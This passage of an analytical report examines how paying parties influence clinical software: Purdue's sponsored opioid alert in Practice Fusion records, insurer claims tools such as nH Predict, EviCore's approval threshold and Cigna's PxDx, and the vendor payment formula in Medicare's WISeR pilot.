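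That comparison does not measure the alert's effect. The second and third alerts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain, so a doctor who treats back injuries would see more alerts than one who treats rashes, and would prescribe more opioids even without them. Practice Fusion had also agreed to send messages about the programme to doctors who already prescribed immediate-release opioids or anti-inflammatory drugs.

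In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release towards extended-release opioids since the launch. It based this on each type's share of prescriptions, but the extended-release share can rise even when doctors prescribe less of both. For example, if immediate-release prescriptions fall from 80 to 54 and extended-release ones from 20 to 18, the extended-release share rises from 20 to 25 percent.

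A better estimate would compare the change in prescribing among doctors who used Practice Fusion before July 2016 with the change among similar doctors who used other software. Suppose extended-release prescriptions per 10,000 visits fell from 50 to 48 in the first group and from 40 to 34 in the second. The estimated effect of the alert is 4 extra prescriptions per 10,000 visits, the difference between the second group's fall of 6 and the first group's fall of 2. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the alert. Looking only at the first group would suggest that the alert reduced prescribing, and comparing the groups only after the launch would put the effect at 14.

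In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), prosecutors claimed that the alerts caused "tens of thousands" of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion agreed to admit this only if it broke the agreement and failed to remedy the breach. Prictor's *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (2022) nevertheless reports the extra prescriptions as an established result.

Even if the claim is correct, fewer than 100,000 extra prescriptions from 230 million alerts is less than one for every 2,300 alerts. A doctor would be unlikely to notice an effect that small, and so would an auditor who reviewed a few hundred visits. The scheme didn't need a large effect on any one decision to pay for itself. Practice Fusion forecast 2,777 new patients, equal to about one for every 2,700 of the 7.5 million patients whose visits triggered an alert in the first five months.

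At the December 2016 meeting, Practice Fusion also presented pain scores for 2,055 patients on extended-release opioids. Pain had fallen in 805 of them (39 percent), stayed the same in 611 and risen in 639, the worst result of the five drug types it compared. These scores gave both companies a reason to ask whether the alert was good for patients, although they are weak evidence about the drugs themselves, since doctors may have given them to patients whose pain was hardest to treat. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme because it had not gone through proper legal review. The documents Practice Fusion then supplied for a review did not explain the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert ran for more than two further years.

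### The settlement and the later convictions

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25,398,300 and the forfeiture of $959,700, the price of the contract. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, some of them unrelated to opioids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the government also alleged that the company had obtained certification for its software by misrepresenting what it could do. The total therefore doesn't measure the harm that the pain alert caused.

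The civil settlement also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Prosecutors alleged that sponsors helped choose the guidelines behind alerts and the conditions that triggered them, and in some cases wrote the text. Practice Fusion did not admit those claims and no court ruled on them, so only the pain alert is a proven case.

Under the agreement, prosecutors would drop two felony charges after three years if Practice Fusion complied. The company also had to publish the underlying documents, and it put more than 400 online. Prosecutors later accused it of violating the terms, and the two sides settled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

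Prosecutors declined to name the manufacturer in January 2020, but Reuters identified it as Purdue the next day, as the Vermont news site VTDigger noted. On 24 November 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiring with Practice Fusion to violate the anti-kickback law. Its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase opioid sales and that Purdue knew such payments were unlawful, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. Purdue was the first drug company convicted over its dealings with a medical-records vendor.

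On 28 April 2026, a federal judge sentenced Purdue to a fine of $3.544 billion and a further $2 billion in forfeiture, mostly for other conduct, such as marketing opioids to doctors it had good reason to suspect of supplying drug abusers. Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that the sentence cleared the way for a bankruptcy settlement that would replace Purdue with a company focused on the public good.

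The investigation also led to the conviction of Steven Mack, one of Practice Fusion's main contacts with Purdue. He admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop to obstruct the investigation. In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation, community service and a $20,000 fine, according to HHS OIG's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

### How anti-kickback law applies to software

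The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully solicit or receive anything of value in return for recommending, or arranging for, the purchase of something that a federal health programme may pay for. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to Prictor. Prosecutors applied the law to software by treating the alert as the recommendation and the fee Purdue paid as the kickback.

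The statute makes the exchange itself a crime, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the alert led to any prescriptions. It covers payments made "overtly or covertly", so telling doctors about Purdue's sponsorship would not by itself have made the payment legal. The law does not forbid every sponsored alert, and the agreement allowed Practice Fusion to run new ones if an independent oversight organisation approved them first.

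The law covers only part of the problem of payer influence. It requires intent, so it would be hard to apply to a company whose software came to favour a sponsor through many small choices. It also concerns payments for recommending a purchase, and an insurer that adjusts its own claims software to refuse more treatment is not obviously making such a payment.

Enforcement depends on someone discovering the payment and its purpose. Practice Fusion repeatedly told the government it had found nothing troubling, and began to cooperate only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to charge it. The government brought this case without a whistle-blower, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney's *$145 Million Settlement Shows the Depth of Government’s Effort*. In the United States, a whistle-blower who sues on the government's behalf over false claims can receive up to 30 percent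 of the award. Prictor notes that Australia offers no such reward, and suggests that drug companies there should disclose what they pay software vendors.

### From fixed rules to learned models

The pain alert was a set of fixed rules, not a model that learned from data. Anyone with the trigger conditions and the menu could check them against the CDC guideline. Investigators with access to the emails could trace the opioid option to the marketing employee who requested it.

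A developer could build the same commercial aim into a learned model through its label. A model trained on Practice Fusion's data to pick the drug type after which pain most often fell would have ranked extended-release opioids last of the five. If the model had instead been rewarded for "Rx lift", it would have favoured them, even if its code never mentioned opioids. The developer of a free medical chatbot funded by drug advertising faces the same choice of measure.

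A learned system could also be more selective. The rules produced alerts for 97,000 providers in five months, whereas a model could learn which doctors tend to change their prescriptions after an alert and show it only to them, leaving an outside auditor fewer examples to find. The payer's influence could outlast its payments, because a model trained to imitate doctors' decisions between 2016 and 2019 would learn from any prescriptions the alert had prompted.

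Opaque scoring is already common in opioid prescribing. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) studied NarxCare, software that calculates a patient's risk of opioid misuse from prescription records. Fifty-two of the 54 prescription-monitoring programmes in US states and territories have adopted it. In January 2017, while the pain alert was running, Virginia's governor announced a $3.1 million grant from Purdue to connect NarxCare with medical records.

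Kabella and colleagues argue that such tools can shift blame for the opioid crisis from manufacturers to patients. Purdue paid to connect the NarxCare score to medical records, but that is not evidence that it altered how NarxCare calculates the score, and a score that flags risky patients could just as well reduce opioid sales. However, the vendor keeps the factors and their weights secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with a guideline as they could with Practice Fusion's menu.

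## Do insurers' claims tools decide in the insurer's favour?

Insurers and the firms they hire can set claims software so that it leads to more refusals, and former employees and internal documents describe companies doing so. It is much harder to establish whether patients lost care they were entitled to. nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, EviCore's software selects which requests its staff will review, and Cigna's PxDx flags claims for doctors to refuse in batches. A doctor formally issues the refusal each time, so the dispute is over how much the software has determined before the doctor acts.

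### The patients' account of nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive and a critic of the industry. Lokken's estate now leads the lawsuit over nH Predict.

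nH Predict bases its forecasts on a database of about six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the forecasts replace the clinicians' decisions that its coverage documents promised. They want to represent everyone who bought one of the company's Medicare Advantage plans and lost benefits because of the tool since 14 November 2019. A widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from their complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, not to how often the forecasts are wrong.

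The most specific evidence of pressure on staff comes from internal naviHealth documents that STAT, a health news outlet, reported on. According to Potter's summary, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. If a coordinator has 20 patients with 17-day forecasts, their stays can exceed the combined 340 days by only 3.4 days. If one patient has a setback and needs ten more days, the others must leave at least 6.6 days early in total to meet the target, even if none of them is recovering faster than expected.

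### UnitedHealth's sworn account

In sworn declarations that UnitedHealth Group filed in February 2026, naviHealth employees describe nH Predict as a planning tool. They say it estimates how long patients will stay, how much function they will regain, how likely they are to return to hospital, and what help they will need when they leave, so a coordinator who expects a discharge next week can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time.

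Coordinators also use the tool to help set the date of the next review, though they make the final choice. They can approve more days but not deny them. Coordinators refer cases to physicians, who decide on denials. According to the declarations, the physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for reviews of continuing stays and 460 for admissions, but only about 122 physicians.

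The company's account of admissions is less clear. According to the declarations, coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they did before. Notes to a January 2022 presentation describe a coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the notes were wrong if they suggested the tool decided whether to authorise an admission.

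### How the date of a review can shorten a stay

Both accounts could be partly true, because the timing of reviews alone can change how many stays end early. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients each need 20 days of care. A coordinator schedules the first review for the day the tool forecasts and repeats it every two days. At each review before day 20, the physician mistakenly ends coverage for 10 percent of the patients, independently of earlier reviews.

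| Forecast | Reviews before day 20 | Patients who lose coverage early | Days of needed care lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 days | Day 18 | 100 | 200 |
| 14 days | Days 14, 16 and 18 | 271 | 1,122 |

The physicians in this example never see the forecast, and they are equally accurate in both rows. Patients still lose more than five times as many days under the lower forecast. The increase would be smaller if a physician who approved a stay on day 14 was likely to approve it again on day 16, because the later reviews would then add fewer mistakes.

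An early review can also be right. If a patient is ready to go home on day 14 and nobody checks until day 18, the insurer pays for four unnecessary days. So it matters whether the forecasts are accurate for the individual patient, and whether the company responds the same way to forecasts that are too short as to those that are too long.

The lawsuit may not settle this question. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Those claims would have required the court to consider whether patients were entitled to more care and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. The remaining contract dispute is about who made the decisions, so UnitedHealth could win by proving that physicians made every denial, even if nH Predict led to earlier reviews and shorter stays.

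### What the Senate's denial rates show

In October 2024, staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published figures that insurers had not been required to disclose. The table shows the percentage of admission requests that each of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied, for three kinds of facility that treat people after a hospital stay. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients for long periods.

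| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6 | 41.8 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7 | 50.9 | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
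| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3 | 39.9 | 49.5 | 61.4 |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 19.7 |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3 | 37.9 | 45.9 | 48.1 |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 72.5 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate across the three kinds of facility rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

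UnitedHealthcare clearly became stricter, but the figures don't show why. naviHealth began some of this work for the company in July 2019, and according to an internal agenda from March 2021, UnitedHealthcare would move its post-acute care to naviHealth. naviHealth brought its own staff, training and forms as well as its software. For example, in April 2022 it told the employees who took requests by phone not to guide doctors' offices through its questions. Such an instruction could increase denials even without the software's forecasts. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023.

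The rehabilitation and long-term hospitals offer a partial check on whether nH Predict explains the rise in denials. In the *Order* (2026) on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the Senate report as showing that denials more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge also accepted sworn evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those two kinds of hospital. Yet by the Senate's counts, UnitedHealthcare refused about 52,000 more requests in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40 percent of the increase came from these hospitals, where, on this evidence, nH Predict was not used.

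The other 60 percent came from skilled nursing facilities, and nH Predict may or may not have contributed. Comparing the rise in denial rates there with the rise at other facilities can't settle whether it did. The nursing facilities' rate multiplied by nine while the others less than doubled, which seems to implicate the tool, but a rate that starts at 54 percent can't multiply by nine. In percentage points, the nursing facilities' rate rose less, by 11 points compared with 28 and 30 for the others.

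Humana has used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019, which also counts against a simple explanation. UnitedHealthcare started from an unusually low rate, and even after the increase it refused a smaller share of nursing requests than CVS did. UnitedHealthcare may have been catching up with its competitors, though that would not make the new rate medically justified.

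Denials can also rise sharply without any new software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care rose by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the Senate staff linked the rise to training sessions. In December 2021, trainers reminded reviewers that this care was a "high-cost intervention". The staff found no evidence showing how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Some of the increase was probably a return to normal, since Humana had denied 57.3 percent of such requests before the pandemic.

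A stable denial rate can also be misleading. CVS denied about 19 percent of nursing requests from 2019 to 2022, but it received many more of them. By the Senate's counts, its denials rose 70 percent over that period, from about 22,000 to 37,000, while its Medicare Advantage membership grew by roughly 40 percent. In April 2021, CVS introduced an AI system to reduce spending on nursing facilities. CVS first expected the system to save about $4 million a year, but seven months later it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

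None of these rates counts stays that an insurer cut short, which is what happened to Lokken. They cover only requests for admission.

### Where patients went, and which denials the company studied

Patients who do not enter a nursing facility often recover at home with visits from nurses and therapists. UnitedHealthcare handled more than four times as many requests for this home health care in 2022 as in 2021. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not tell how many of the requests were for patients who had first been refused a nursing stay. UnitedHealthcare said requests rose because it had begun to require authorization for some home care, Medicare had shortened the standard payment period from 60 days to 30, and patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The first two changes would produce more requests without any more patients. As for the third, home health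 use in traditional Medicare fell slightly in 2022.

In December 2022 UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning on denials that patients were likely to appeal. An email described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. Patients would have gained if the software had found faulty denials whether or not patients were likely to appeal, but a model trained on past appeals learns which patients appeal as well as which denials are wrong. If patients would contest only 10 of 100 faulty denials, a company could eliminate its reversals by correcting just those 10, and the other 90 patients would go without care. The emails describe proposals, and the Senate staff do not report that the company built such a system.

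### The Lokken case in December 2026

No court has decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose coverage, and the case is still some way from trial. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued by the magistrate judge in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. It requires the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the judge moved a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told the parties to propose extensions to other deadlines (Elkins, 2026, *Minute Entry*).

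At that hearing the judge also allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. The defence matters because the plaintiffs calculate their losses from the premiums members paid. They argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members were paying for a review by clinicians and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. On that theory, members could have overpaid even if each denial was medically sound. The plaintiffs cite an earlier case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had kept the disputed practice from its regulator. The defence may therefore depend partly on what UnitedHealth told Medicare about its reviews.

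### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests for scans, heart procedures, cancer treatment and other specialised care. It works for more than 100 insurers, which together cover about 100 million people. In 2024 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported that EviCore uses software that some insiders call "the dial".

The software estimates how likely a request is to be approved, and approves it at once if the score is high enough. It can't deny requests, so it sends the rest to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees told the reporters that EviCore could move the cut-off. The company might review every request with less than a 95 percent chance of approval, or only those below 75 percent.

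Suppose EviCore receives 10,000 requests, and its model gives 1,500 of them a 75 to 95 percent chance of approval. Raising the cut-off from 75 to 95 percent sends those 1,500 to review. If staff refuse 20 percent of them, they will deny 300 more requests, although the model has not changed. The 20 percent is an assumption, but if the model's scores are accurate, staff will refuse between 5 and 25 percent, or 75 to 375 requests.

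The extra reviews can easily pay for themselves. One former EviCore doctor said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour. At that pace, 1,500 requests would take a doctor 100 hours. A heart catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart to examine it, costs around $3,500. If all 300 refused requests were for that procedure, the insurer would avoid $1.05 million in bills, less the cost of any substitute tests.

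A company can raise the cut-off without being biased, because automatic approval lets through some requests that a careful reviewer would rightly refuse. But EviCore's reasons for moving it, as former employees described them, had nothing to do with the patients' condition, and that counts against the company. They said it increased reviews when it was not saving insurers enough to justify its contracts, sometimes without the insurers' knowledge, and relaxed them when doctors or employers complained.

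Some contracts gave EviCore a direct financial stake in lowering spending on claims. Under a risk contract, EviCore becomes responsible for paying a category of claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost to $9 million, it keeps the $1 million difference or shares it with the insurer.

In reply, Cigna told ProPublica that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce doctors' paperwork. It added that the teams that develop algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers, and that EviCore bases its decisions on current medical evidence. Much of this could be true even if the former employees' account is accurate. Software that can only approve requests will still lead to more denials if the company sets it to approve fewer of them, and the reviewers may not know that the setting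 has changed.

Whether the extra refusals are justified then depends on the quality of the medical guidelines. A 2018 federal audit found that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients, and the company retrained its staff. Single cases are hard to judge even in hindsight. EviCore twice refused a heart catheterisation for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man with heart failure symptoms, and later approved a cheaper stress test. He died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Three of the four heart specialists whom the reporters consulted considered the catheterisation appropriate, and the fourth would have chosen the stress test.

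Outside data on EviCore are mixed. It fully or partly refused almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas, compared with about 7 percent for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But EviCore handles costly procedures that insurers scrutinise more closely, so the rates should differ anyway. It also handled more than 60 percent of CVS's authorization requests, and the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that denial rates in the categories EviCore handled stayed stable from 2019 to 2022. The stable rates give no sign of a large adjustment for CVS in those years, but the setting could have been strict from the start.

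Denial rates may also miss part of the effect, because they do not count requests that doctors never make. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, that requests for heart scans had fallen by 38 percent in a little over a year. The company calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors learning what the evidence supports. Doctors told the reporters that they had given up on legitimate requests because fighting EviCore took too much effort.

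### Cigna's batch denials

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks claims against a list of tests and treatments, each with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. This is much simpler than a predictive model. If a doctor bills for one of these with a diagnosis that does not match, the software flags the claim for refusal. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors then signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

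That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At EviCore's reported minimum of 15 cases an hour, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours.

A fast refusal can still be correct, because if Cigna should never pay for a test with a given diagnosis, the patient's file would not change the decision. But a doctor who does not open the file can't find an exception. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test, which confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, the company upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

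When refusals cost less to process, insurers can save money by refusing smaller claims. Former executives said that Cigna had paid many small bills because an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Suppose a review costs $200 and a test costs $350. Reviewing every claim for the test saves money only if staff refuse more than 57 percent of them. If a review costs almost nothing, it saves money even when staff refuse only a small share. Cigna also expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

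Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and that it was "incorrect" to call it a way to reject claims unexamined. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill but does not prevent care.

An internal presentation from 2014 is hard to reconcile with the claim about faster payment. Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time it paid every claim for this test without review, so adding it could not speed up any approvals. Staff estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They also warned of a "negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. The official who led the system's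 development said that it identified claims the company had a right to deny, and the new rule may have been medically sound. Still, the presentation shows that Cigna directly weighed its own savings when deciding what the software would refuse. Such evidence of how a payer chose a setting is rare.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna of refusing thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna has called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

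In March 2025 a judge let part of the case continue but found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. The judge also agreed with Cigna that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. It is hard for patients to show that PxDx was responsible, because they may have no way of knowing which system handled their claim. By 12 August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They still hope to represent a larger group.

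### An earlier case from car insurance

Car insurers faced similar questions years earlier over Colossus, a program from Computer Sciences Corporation. It suggests how much to pay someone injured in an accident, based on the injuries and treatment that the insurer's staff enter. Insurers tune it using a sample of their own past settlements, so the choice of sample affects later offers. Suppose an insurer has settled ten similar neck injuries, eight for $10,000 and two for $30,000, for an average of $14,000. If the insurer leaves out the two larger settlements as unusual, the average falls to $10,000, and a program tuned to match that average will suggest 29 percent less.

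In October 2010 Allstate, one of the largest American car insurers, agreed to pay $10 million to settle an examination of its use of Colossus by regulators from 45 states. The regulators criticised the company for tuning the program inconsistently between regions and overseeing it poorly, but they did not find that it had systematically underpaid injured people. Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and to supervise the tuning more closely. Unlike the patients suing Cigna, the regulators could examine how the company managed the software without first proving that the software had handled a particular person's claim.

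## What happens when an AI vendor is paid from the care that is not paid for?

EviCore's risk contracts let the company keep part of what insurers did not spend. Outsiders know of these contracts mainly from news reports, but the US government has published the terms of a similar arrangement. Since January 2026, six technology companies have reviewed requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, and each earns a share of what Medicare saves when the company refuses a request.

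The pilot is called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, plans to continue it through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company for each state. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that do not heal.

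A doctor can ask for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays it. If the vendor refuses a request and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim.

Traditional Medicare already had private contractors that reviewed some claims. CMS pays them according to what the reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). They therefore gain nothing from a refusal. In the pilot, CMS, as the payer, saves money when a vendor refuses a request. It shares the saving with the vendor, so the vendor also gains from refusals.

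### How CMS calculates the payment

The formula appears in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), which reflects an amended agreement with the vendors. For each refusal that qualifies,

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare would have spent. CMS takes the past year's approved claims for the service in that state, adjusts them to current prices, leaves out the patient's share and averages the total cost of the visit. When the vendor reviews a claim after treatment, CMS uses the amount of that claim instead.

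The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made without the pilot. For each service in each state, it equals the share of claims that the existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The 25 percent payment rate is the same for every service and state.

The quality multiplier depends on a score for accuracy, speed and similar measures. A vendor that earns at least 85 percent of the available points is paid in full. One that earns between 60 and 84 percent receives 95 percent of the full payment, and one that earns less than 60 percent still receives 90 percent.

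The guide explains how to calculate the discount but lists no values. The table shows how much the vendor would earn from a refusal, assuming a benchmark of $3,000 and a full quality score.

| Discount | Vendor's net share | Payment per refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25% | $750 |
| 10% | 22.5% | $675 |
| 40% | 15% | $450 |

The examples below use $450, which may be low. GAO cites an earlier finding that staff manually review fewer than 1 percent of Medicare claims, so the 2025 denial rate for many services could be well under 40 percent. But the listed services may attract more scrutiny than most.

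CMS has published the formula, so the vendors' interest, unlike Purdue's, is not secret. But a patient may still never hear of it. The guide requires a refusal letter to explain the decision and how to challenge it, but not to mention that the vendor earns money from refusals. Patients and doctors also cannot see the vendors' thresholds for automatic approval.

### What a refusal is worth

In this illustration, a refusal that stands earns the vendor $450 and an approval earns nothing. A vendor with 1,000 such refusals in a quarter makes $450,000. If its quality score falls below 60 percent, it loses a tenth of that, or $45,000. Each refusal then earns it $405, so the vendor can recover the loss with 112 more refusals that stand.

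The multiplier slightly reduces the profit on every refusal without making any refusal unprofitable. It also stops falling at 90 percent, so a vendor whose score drops from 55 percent to 30 faces no further reduction. A vendor that slips only into the middle band needs just 53 more refusals to make up the difference.

The quality score alone gives a vendor little financial reason to avoid refusing valid requests, so protection against such refusals must come mostly from the other safeguards. This does not mean that a vendor will refuse valid requests.

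### Testing the safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several of the pilot's rules discourage wrongful refusals, including one that requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington state, stresses in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its AI can approve requests but not refuse them. The cut-off for automatic approval can still affect the number of refusals, as with EviCore.

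Clinician review makes refusing more expensive than approving automatically. Suppose a clinician costs the vendor $200 an hour and decides four cases an hour. Each refusal then costs $50, which leaves $400 of the $450. On a service with a $300 benchmark, the vendor would receive $45, which is $5 less than the review costs. The vendor therefore has little reason to refuse cheap treatments and a strong reason to refuse expensive ones. Nerve-stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). At a net share of 15 percent, refusing one would bring in $2,580.

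CMS also pays only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits the request. A vendor therefore can't earn $450 each time it turns down the same request, but it gains just as much from the first refusal. Under the guide, a request made more than 120 days after the initial decision counts as new, so a vendor that refuses a patient's injection in January and again in June can earn $900.

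Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. If they win with a resubmission made within 120 days, the vendor loses its payment. Whether this deters a wrongful refusal depends on how many doctors persist. If a share r of them resubmit once and succeed, and each review costs $50, the vendor's average gain from a wrongful refusal is

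$450 × (1 − r) − $50 − $50 × r = $400 − $500 × r.

Refusing a request makes the vendor money on average unless more than 80 percent of doctors resubmit and win. The vendor also decides the resubmission, so it loses $450 if it finds that the first refusal was wrong.

Outside reviewers decide appeals, and CMS takes back the vendor's payment if an appeal succeeds. But a patient can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until the doctor has provided the treatment. After a refusal, the doctor must give the patient a notice before treatment that Medicare may not cover it. A patient who then goes without treatment because they cannot risk the bill has no claim to appeal, and the vendor keeps its $450.

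Even if patients appealed as often as Medicare Advantage members did in 2024, they would contest only 11.5 percent of refusals. If every appeal against a wrongful refusal succeeded and nobody resubmitted, the vendor would still gain about $348 on average from each wrongful refusal, after paying for the review. CMS would have to add a fine of more than $3,000 for each successful appeal to remove that gain, whereas recoupment only returns the original payment. CMS may also pay vendors half their projected earnings before the resubmission period ends and settle the difference later.

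Audits and removal from the pilot could be much stronger deterrents. Audit results have only a small effect on pay through the quality score, but CMS can also withhold payments or end a vendor's participation. Suppose a vendor expects $3 million in profit from the rest of its contract, and refusing 300 more requests this quarter would earn it $135,000. If those refusals raised its chance of removal by more than 4.5 percentage points, the vendor would lose money on average. The pilot's protection for patients therefore depends heavily on whether vendors believe CMS will find wrongful refusals and act on them.

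An exemption rule also affects the vendors' choices. Doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90 percent approved can become exempt from review, and vendors earn nothing from exempt doctors. A doctor with ten requests can still qualify after one refusal, but a second keeps the doctor under review, where the vendor may still earn money from them. However, a vendor that exempts a doctor whose requests are nearly all valid saves the cost of checking them.

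### How many requests the vendors refused

Most of what outsiders know about the vendors' decisions comes from a public-records lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the pilot's design. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that CMS released. Two vendors refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. For scale, KFF counted about 207,500 people across all six states who received one of the listed services in 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because one patient can account for several refusals.

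A refusal rate above 50 percent is consistent with a vendor responding to the payment formula, but also with doctors being new to the paperwork. Vendors may refuse a request for technical errors or missing documents, and doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed prior authorization before. The guide's conditions for payment do not exclude these refusals, provided the request contains basic details such as the patient's Medicare number, so a vendor could profit when a doctor gives up on a valid but badly documented request. However, CMS's shorter summary describes payment only for requests that fail the coverage criteria.

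Hospitals in Washington reported that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons, according to the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who has sponsored an effort to repeal the pilot. Hospitals lose revenue when a vendor refuses treatment, so they also have a financial stake. A sample of refused requests, reviewed by doctors whose pay does not depend on the answer, would be better evidence than either side's account.

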